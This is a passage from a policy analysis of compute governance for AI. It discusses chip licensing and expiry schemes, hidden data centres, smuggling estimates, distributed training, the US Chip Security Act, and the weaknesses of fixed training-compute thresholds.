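Rules need updating as the technology changes and as people find mistakes in the firmware. To make sure owners install the updates, each version could expire after perhaps three months, after which the chip locks or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules. But expiry would let any approver lock the world's chips by refusing to sign the next version. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips would have the most to gain, since it could shut down everyone else's.

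When the approvers cannot agree on a new version, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of them extend the current one, but that fraction is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and privately extend the old one for its own data centres. If the approvers are three rival blocs and an extension needs two of them, any two can threaten the third. Chips could attest to the version they are running, but this would not help with chips that an owner claimed to have lost. The approvers' signing devices could also number everything they sign, so that nobody could secretly sign two versions for the same period, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

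If updates were voluntary, the approvers could no longer lock chips. Owners would presumably install only versions that allowed them to do more, so rules could loosen but never tighten. That would reassure an owner who feared that a future update might make the chips report to a foreign government, but it would be little help to a regulator who discovered that the limit of 10^26 FLOP was too high and wanted to lower it.

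### Promises an owner cannot take back

A developer that owns chips could also restrict itself. It would make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, setting its chips to block any training beyond 10^26 FLOP for, say, two years. The chips would attest to this setting, and nobody, including the developer, could cancel it early. A rival could make the same commitment in return, and neither would have to accept an outside rule-maker.

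Neither developer would want to commit its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking turns with a few chips at a time. If one developer commits 2,000 of its 20,000 chips and its rival fails to match them, only a tenth of its chips are tied up. To avoid a gap when the commitments end, both could promise to renew well before the expiry date. A missed renewal would then give the other side warning while the old commitments still held.

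Owners also need protection from whoever controls the licences. A baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, would guarantee some uses that nobody could revoke. It might permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or running particular models that some authority had once approved as safe.

Such a baseline could greatly reduce the harm from a withheld licence. If it allowed groups of 16 chips, for example, the developer could divide its cluster into 1,250 groups. Each group would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 400-billion-weight model and answer customers' questions. But a group would need 500 years to train a model using 10^26 FLOP. The developer could therefore stay in business but could not train large models. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips used for inference might normally run this way,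 without a licence.

The drawback of an irrevocable right is that nobody can correct a mistake in it. If someone found a way to link many small groups into one large cluster, no update could reliably close the loophole. A model that looked safe when it was approved might prove dangerous years later, and the chips would still run it. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too difficult for the first flexHEG devices.

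### False alarms and sabotage

Even a rare fault becomes frequent across 20,000 chips. If each chip wrongly locked itself once in 30 years on average, the cluster would lose nearly two chips a day. That might be tolerable if the owner could get a replacement licence within minutes, since Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost nine interruptions a day for other reasons. A fault that affected every chip at once would be much worse.

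Location checks could cause that kind of fault. A server at a known place measures how long a chip takes to reply, and a slow reply means the chip could be far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location when the measurements fail to rule it out. If the chip locked itself on the same assumption, a congested network could stop chips in a data centre that had followed the rules. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing such false alarms as an open problem. A regulator could allow a grace period or slow the chips before stopping them, although a smuggler would get the same extra time.

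Licensing also creates new targets for sabotage. In Petrie's 2025 design, the regulator's public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the matching private key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. Requiring several keys for each signature would make theft harder, and using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

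An attacker could shut chips down temporarily just by cutting their network connection. Petrie proposes making licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection, and planning for satellite links or couriers carrying licences on storage devices. Longer licences make this attack less harmful, but they give a cheating developer more time before its chips stop. With 30-day licences, it could do another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of forbidden work.

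In Petrie and colleagues' design, the sensors that detect tampering and the circuits that then destroy the chip are not connected to the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them remotely. A hacker who took over that processor might stop the chip but could not use the processor to destroy it.

### Coercion and sovereignty

A government can abuse a licensing system without hacking it, by refusing renewals to a political opponent's company or threatening to cut off AI services to another country's hospitals and banks. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason, and notes that nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing the power.

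Partial protections against abuse are possible in theory. Chips that have to prove their location could anonymously contact servers run by several rival states, so that no server could single out one owner's chips and ignore them. A regulator could also publish the licences it had issued, though Petrie and colleagues say it is harder to prove that it had not issued one. These measures make abuse more visible or require more governments to take part in it, but a coalition large enough to control the licences could still use them against a weaker country.

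Foreign buyers who accept a location check might reasonably fear that a licence requirement would follow. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists periodic location checks and software authentication among the possible mechanisms, and raises the question of whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* goes further and proposes fixed sets, bandwidth limits and offline licences as ways to enforce export conditions.

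Supporters of these controls reply that buyers might otherwise get no chips at all. CNAS argues that controls on the chip could allow narrower export restrictions, aimed at particular users or uses instead of whole countries. A chip with a licence may be an improvement for a buyer who would otherwise be banned, but a buyer who can already get chips freely would lose independence for no obvious benefit.

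### Verification without an off-switch

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a pause on dangerous training needs measures to prevent violations as well as checks to detect them. They compare this to tax collection, where employers withhold tax from wages and auditors look for cheating afterwards. A tax office can collect an unpaid bill years late, but a regulator may be unable to recover every copy of a dangerous model. Binding rules could also protect smaller states, which have few ways to punish a powerful state for breaking its word.

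Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement between major powers would probably be more stable if it relied on verification alone. Under verification, each side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation by the other. If the chips enforce the limits, a side that has secretly learned to bypass the controls can get ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. The rival would have to find its own way around the controls before it could respond, and a cheating side with a veto over new rules could block changes.

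They support this with a simple model of two states that can keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. The agreement can hold, they find, if racing brings at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the first to cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and each side values winning only moderately more than the present balance of power, at about one and a half times as much. The importance of a quick response shows up in a rough calculation. Give the present balance a value of 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. The first state to cheat can then expect:

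0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

The expected value of cheating is almost exactly what the state already has. If its rival can respond so quickly that the chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, the expected value drops to about 0.68, and cheating becomes worse than complying. The result depends heavily on how states value the possible outcomes. A state that valued victory at three times the present balance would still cheat with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

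Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage. Detecting the violation would then leave the other side too little time to respond, so the chips would have to prevent it. Aarne and Petrie did not find such cases plausible in April 2025. If they are plausible, licences that last for weeks are also inadequate, because withholding a renewal would stop the computing too late. Only a chip that could recognise and block the forbidden operation itself would be quick enough.

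Verification alone may also be available sooner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential computations, neither of which requires a means of switching off another country's chips.

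States that rejected a general off-switch might still accept licences as a way to deal with missing chips. A government could claim to have lost 2,000 H100s that it had actually moved to a secret site, and inspectors would have no good way to check the claim. If the chips needed licences to run, the government could offer to let the licences for those 2,000 lapse. It would lose nothing if the chips were really gone, but if it had hidden them, it would no longer be able to use them.

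## Chips and training runs the meter does not cover

Letting a licence lapse stops a chip only if the chip needs a licence to run, and the chips in today's data centres do not. Even if the developer's 20,000 H100s had perfect meters, the developer could break its promise on other hardware, such as older accelerators, gaming cards, smuggled chips or machines in an undeclared building. It could also rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the training run.

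In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's task into three sub-problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rule, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. Meters help only with the first. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the other two sub-problems had received less attention.

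They argue that as the compute threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. At a monitored site, inspectors can still cut the power if every measurement fails, and this works equally well under a low limit. Governments could also halt production of new chips if they could not track it, because production depends on very few suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, for example, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Hidden sites don't depend on a few suppliers in this way. With a lower threshold, a site needs fewer chips to break the rule, so it is harder to distinguish from any other building.

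The argument assumes that governments would use those last resorts. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. If a state refused to close its data centres or to let anyone halt its chip factories, the first two sub-problems would be much harder than they appear in the paper.

### How small a data centre can hide

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The times assume 40 per cent utilisation.

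| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years | 9.5 months |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. It stands out because few buildings of that size have cooling towers. The smallest site in the table fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that satellites can dependably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, but the evidence is thin. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis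 and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites would work fairly well for checking the developer's promise, because a site too small to find reliably by satellite would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a single container of chips could break in nine months.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding unmetered chips. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A verifier looking for a data centre that draws only 0.1 megawatts would have to pick out one customer among millions of ordinary businesses. An owner can also generate its own power, which the utility would have no record of.

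Public records give some idea of how many chips remain to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since an Epoch AI change log equates 1 million H100-equivalents with around 5 per cent of its total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with powers of inspection should find far more.

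Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company, another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days, though their gigawatt of power demand would be very hard to conceal. A more realistic worry is a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they say nobody can rule out with full confidence.

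### Older chips and gaming cards

Older accelerators can do the same work if there are enough of them. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak rate in 16-bit formats, so about 63,000 A100s would match the developer's cluster. The chips alone would use nearly twice as much electricity, which makes a large site of old chips easier to find than a site of new ones. Many older chips lack the security features that a meter would rely on. Instruments outside the chip might meter them, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such methods would work in every case.

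The analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Registering every gaming computer would be impractical, but the limited memory on each graphics card offers some protection against large unmetered training runs. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight itself, its latest adjustment and some running averages. A model with 400 billion weights needs about 6.4 terabytes, which would fill 80 H100s or 267 RTX 4090 gaming cards before training even started. The gaming cards would then have to exchange data constantly over slow connections. Gaming cards are a more serious problem for a rule with a low threshold, because a small model fits on a few of them.

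### Where the smuggling estimate comes from

Tavenner's interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cites "one estimate" that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source. It is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which gives a central figure of 466,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which corresponded to 378,000 physical chips.

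Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that the true number of chips is between 211,000 and 1.09 million. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so the central estimate is higher when measured in H100-equivalents, at 660,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up nearly nine tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them when it counted. Epoch AI then lowered the total for allegations that might be false or chips that never arrived, and raised it for undetected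 smuggling, which brought the estimate to about 530,000.

The second method multiplied the probable number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000 chips. The two estimates agree within their margins of error, but those margins are very wide. The first estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

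Other evidence makes large-scale smuggling hard to dismiss. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

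Three per cent of the smuggled computing power would be enough to duplicate the developer's cluster. But the chips are probably scattered among many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s would need 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about three months to reach 10^24.

A company can also use chips remotely without importing them. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allow. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A search for smuggled hardware would not find rented chips, because they may be at the location listed in their export papers.

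### Training with little communication between sites

Limits on cluster size or bandwidth are based on the assumption that the chips training a model must exchange results after every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, relaxes that requirement. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes to the weights, and all continue from the result.

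Exchanging weights less often greatly weakens a bandwidth limit. At 1 gigabyte per second, exchanges after each of a million steps would take 25 years. If the sites exchanged weights only once every 500 steps, they would need 2,000 exchanges, which would take less than three weeks.

Splitting a training run across several small clusters also weakens limits on cluster size. Five clusters of 16 H100s working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year, while a single cluster would need five years. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 500 such clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters joined in this way, but inspectors would have to find them and show that they were connected.

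During training, sixteen H100s can hold a model of at most 80 billion weights in memory, at 16 bytes per weight. A larger model would have to be divided between clusters, which would then need to exchange data far more often. A cap on cluster size therefore restricts the largest models better than it restricts the total amount of training.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Participants in Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 0.5% of the developer's limit, but almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban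 training, and far above the 10^22 FLOP at which they would require approval.

Spreading a run across distant sites causes a modest loss of efficiency. INTELLECT-1's chips were computing 83 per cent of the time when the sites were on three continents, and 96 per cent when all were in the United States. At 83 per cent, a run that takes the developer 145 days would take 175. Copies of a model trained at separate sites may also learn less from each operation, although researchers at Google reported in 2025 that this loss shrinks as models grow. Nobody has publicly tried the method near 10^26 FLOP, where coordinating dozens of large sites could cause new problems.

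Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-communication training to make any given threshold harder to enforce, because it lets smaller sites and consumer cards contribute. Falling compute needs would make enforcement harder still by lowering the threshold itself. But dividing a run among sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 80 container-sized sites and 8,000 H100s in total, or more after accounting for lost efficiency. Satellites might not detect the individual sites, but people would still have to buy the chips, install them and keep the work secret.

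### Adding up work across providers

A developer can divide a run among cloud companies without a new training method if each part is a separate stage, and low-communication training also lets the parts run at the same time. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer rented equal shares from four companies, each would record about 17 million H100-hours, a quarter of the limit, so no single company's records would show a violation.

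A regulator could find the total by pooling reports from the cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours and warn at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data. If the warning came at 10 per cent and went to the same regulator, all four companies would report the developer, and the regulator could add up the figures. The developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the warning level at each one.

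A lower threshold would catch training runs split into smaller parts, but it would also cover many more innocent customers. At 1 per cent, or 690,000 chip-hours, it would cover anyone who used 80 H100s for a year. The regulator would also have to recognise the same customer under different company names, so Ansari includes the real owners and key staff among the details that providers should check. Ansari considers these checks straightforward at one provider but difficult to coordinate between several.

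A regulator who knows how many chip-hours a customer rented still has to find out whether the jobs belonged to one model. Classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers, according to Ansari. But sites training the same model have to exchange weights from time to time, so a regulator with access to the providers' network records could look for customers whose training jobs ran over the same months and sent similar amounts of data to each other. A match would justify questions but would not be proof, since companies also copy models between sites for backup.

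If every site had interlocks, their merged log would give the total directly. A single unmetered site would make that total unreliable, because its results would enter the other sites as outside data with no recorded history. Providers in other countries cause a similar gap in pooled reports. A domestic regulator can demand figures from foreign companies that do business in its country but has little power over the rest, so complete coverage would need an agreement between governments.

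### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would track hardware instead of customers. Each accelerator would get a unique identity at the factory, and the registry would record its every owner and location until it is destroyed. Ansari rates this as near-term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site, with any transfer elsewhere forbidden by default.

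For chips already sold, the registry would depend on owners' declarations and old sales records. Even for new chips, an entry records only where a chip is supposed to be. If many chips are missing, a few random checks can reveal it. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs really were gone, an inspector who asked to see seven chosen at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

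Location checks could reduce the number of visits. The ping-based method times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

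IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this kind of software as feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central registry. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based geolocation. According to Tavenner's interview, the researchers still see serious limitations in ping-based geolocation and would keep inspections for following up on suspicious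 cases.

Alerts about such cases are of little use without enough staff to investigate them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 8 December 2026, the US Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was close to voting on it. The bill dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill.

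The text of that defence bill came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the package.

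The March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the United States. The mechanism would have to help detect whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and Commerce would choose among options that include ping-based checks and periodic audits. Exporters would also have to report chips whose location they could not confirm and any signs of tampering.

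In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says they have no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also notes that the original bill set the first deadline at 180 days, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, disputes this, saying that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the tracking (*MIT Technology Review*, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the representatives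 put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

Published assessments are better evidence than a private conversation, and several support Foster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that could be in place in about a year, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the available methods mature. The industry is right that nobody has tested mandatory checks across the whole export market. But the March text would require verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the Act passes, so Commerce could start with something simple.

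Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Checking locations only occasionally avoids much of the problem of scale. But even accurate checks can't show who is using a chip or for what, because the Act concerns where chips are and not what they compute.

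The wider defence bill comes slightly closer to regulating use. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which could cover Chinese customers of foreign data centres. This would restrict who may use a chip, but again would not measure the work done on it.

The Act could still provide part of a future registry. Rehman notes that the March version allows Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. The record would omit chips that stay in the United States, so if the developer's 20,000 H100s were in Texas, the Act would not apply to them.

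## When a correct count misses the danger

Suppose every chip has a working meter, nobody hides anything, and the developer with 20,000 H100s keeps its promise to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer could still own some of the most capable models in the world. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers all stages of training, not just pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). With Anthropic's methods, the developer's cluster could train at least two such models a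 year.

### Compute as a filter and as a limit

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for using training compute to regulate AI. More compute tends to produce more capable models, developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then help determine which safeguards they need.

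*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. In one of its examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over twenty times as many weights. The difference in training compute was much smaller because Llama was trained on more text. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Even so, Meta needed only about a fifth of the compute to surpass a model less than a year older.

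Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hooker's doubts about relying on a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks compute tracks frontier capabilities less closely than outsiders expect. He also said that regulation had missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because it relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

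Heim and Koessler's filter can still work despite this if regulators set it low enough and keep revising it. If it catches too many models, their developers have to do some extra paperwork and testing. The developer's promise is less reliable, because the compute limit is its only restriction on what a model can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest compute limits as a simple way for states to give temporary guarantees that they will not exceed existing capabilities. How long such a guarantee can last depends on how fast the methods improve.

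### How quickly the needed computation falls

If a given ability needs r times less training compute each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

With r = 3, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this rate using models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies their range to the running example, at 40 per cent utilisation.

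| Halving time | Fall per year | Compute needed after three years | Time for 20,000 H100s | Time for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 24 days | 16 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 days | 4 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 day | 20 days |

After only three years, the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. The range also describes an average over different abilities, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or more slowly. This is still the most useful published range for the calculation, but its data end before the recent acceleration, so the faster rows deserve more weight than the interval alone suggests. Epoch AI has since developed a way to separate the two causes of progress by comparing models' scores on its index with the compute used to train them.

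So even with a perfect meter, the promise permits more capable models each year. At the middle rate, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2029 would match one trained with 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP using 2026 methods. The promise would still slow the developer down relative to a rival without a limit, which could use the same better methods on a larger run.

Cheaper training also makes secret projects easier. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for Plan A, a proposal to slow AI development. The plan calls for publishing advances in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replies that much depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. He guesses that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since are about three times as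 efficient, so copying it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Those are an outsider's guesses. At the middle rate in the table, another three years would reduce that to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

Regulators can revise a threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, then in June 2026 began recommending 10^25 for large developers. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for them.

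The two recommendations serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise because, by Ansari's account, the compute used to train them has doubled about every six months, while a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall. If both started at 10^26 FLOP, after three years of these trends the first would be 6.4 × 10^27 and the second 4.4 × 10^24, about 1,450 times lower than the first.

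David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. He said that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the leading models and that the cost of complying would favour well-funded companies (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic disclosed how little computation most of its models needed, which weakens the first point. The second is fair, though a law can exempt small companies, as New York's does with a revenue condition. But a small company could also train a dangerous model, and such an exemption would cover it.

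Lowering the limit in a ban causes more trouble than lowering a reporting threshold. If the developer's limit fell at the middle rate, it would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, and the three permitted models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would all exceed it. The rule would have to exempt existing models, and the developer could keep using abilities that nobody else was now allowed to create. Lower limits also extend the rule to more small sites that are hard to find.

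### Ability gained outside the counted run

Better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of counted operations. Developers can also add capability through work that a narrow count leaves out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines such work, including fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and heavier computation at inference.

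Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model. Reinforcement learning at this stage has brought the largest recent gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. Their pretraining results were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 16.6 points a year. If both sets of scores use the same scale, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

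The developer's promise already covers fine-tuning, since it counts every operation used to produce the weights. If that count applied to everyone, it would also restrict people who contribute very little. A health service adapting a public model of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to its medical records could add only 10^24 FLOP before the total reached 10^26. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under that approach, someone could add 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP to one of the developer's permitted models, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26, without taking on a provider's duties.

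Distillation, one form of model reuse, gives a student model some of its teacher's ability, but the student has new weights and its count starts at zero. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's count helps when the same developer trained both. If the rule counted outside teachers too, it would ban trivial projects. A school might use 10^20 FLOP to train a spelling checker small enough to run on a phone, with practice sentences from two commercial chatbots that each took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The school's total would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit. A rule could count outside teachers only when their outputs make up most of the training data, but checking this would require evidence of where the data came from.

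Model expansion starts with a small trained model, enlarges it, for instance by copying some of its layers, and continues training. An interlock's log would include the small model's operations in the total, so the count could be complete. But developers expand models to save computation, so the same number of operations would produce a more capable model than it did when the regulator chose the limit, and counting more operations cannot correct for that. Including the small model's operations would also restrict a research institute that expanded a public model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP to handle its country's minority languages. The institute would have 2 × 10^25 FLOP left before reaching the limit, however harmless its model.

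### Longer reasoning and combined models

A model can also do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, neither of which changes its weights. The developer's 400-billion-weight model needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so ten thousand attempts at one problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The cluster would finish them in about seven minutes at 10 per cent utilisation, and the count of training compute would not increase.

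A quota for each inference job would widen the count, but one strict enough to stop those attempts would also stop someone from translating a few thousand books with the same model. A meter also couldn't distinguish attempts to design a new antibiotic from attempts to design a new poison. A customer could split the job among several accounts, so the provider would have to link accounts as well as count tokens. Quotas make the most sense for a few models that tests have already shown to be dangerous when they reason for a long time.

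Petrie and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could combine several permitted models into one system. One model might plan a project, another write the code and a third check for mistakes. If the developer combined all three of its permitted models this way, the system's training compute would total 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but no single model would have passed 10^26. Blocking the developer from merging the models' weights would not prevent this, because the models only exchange text.

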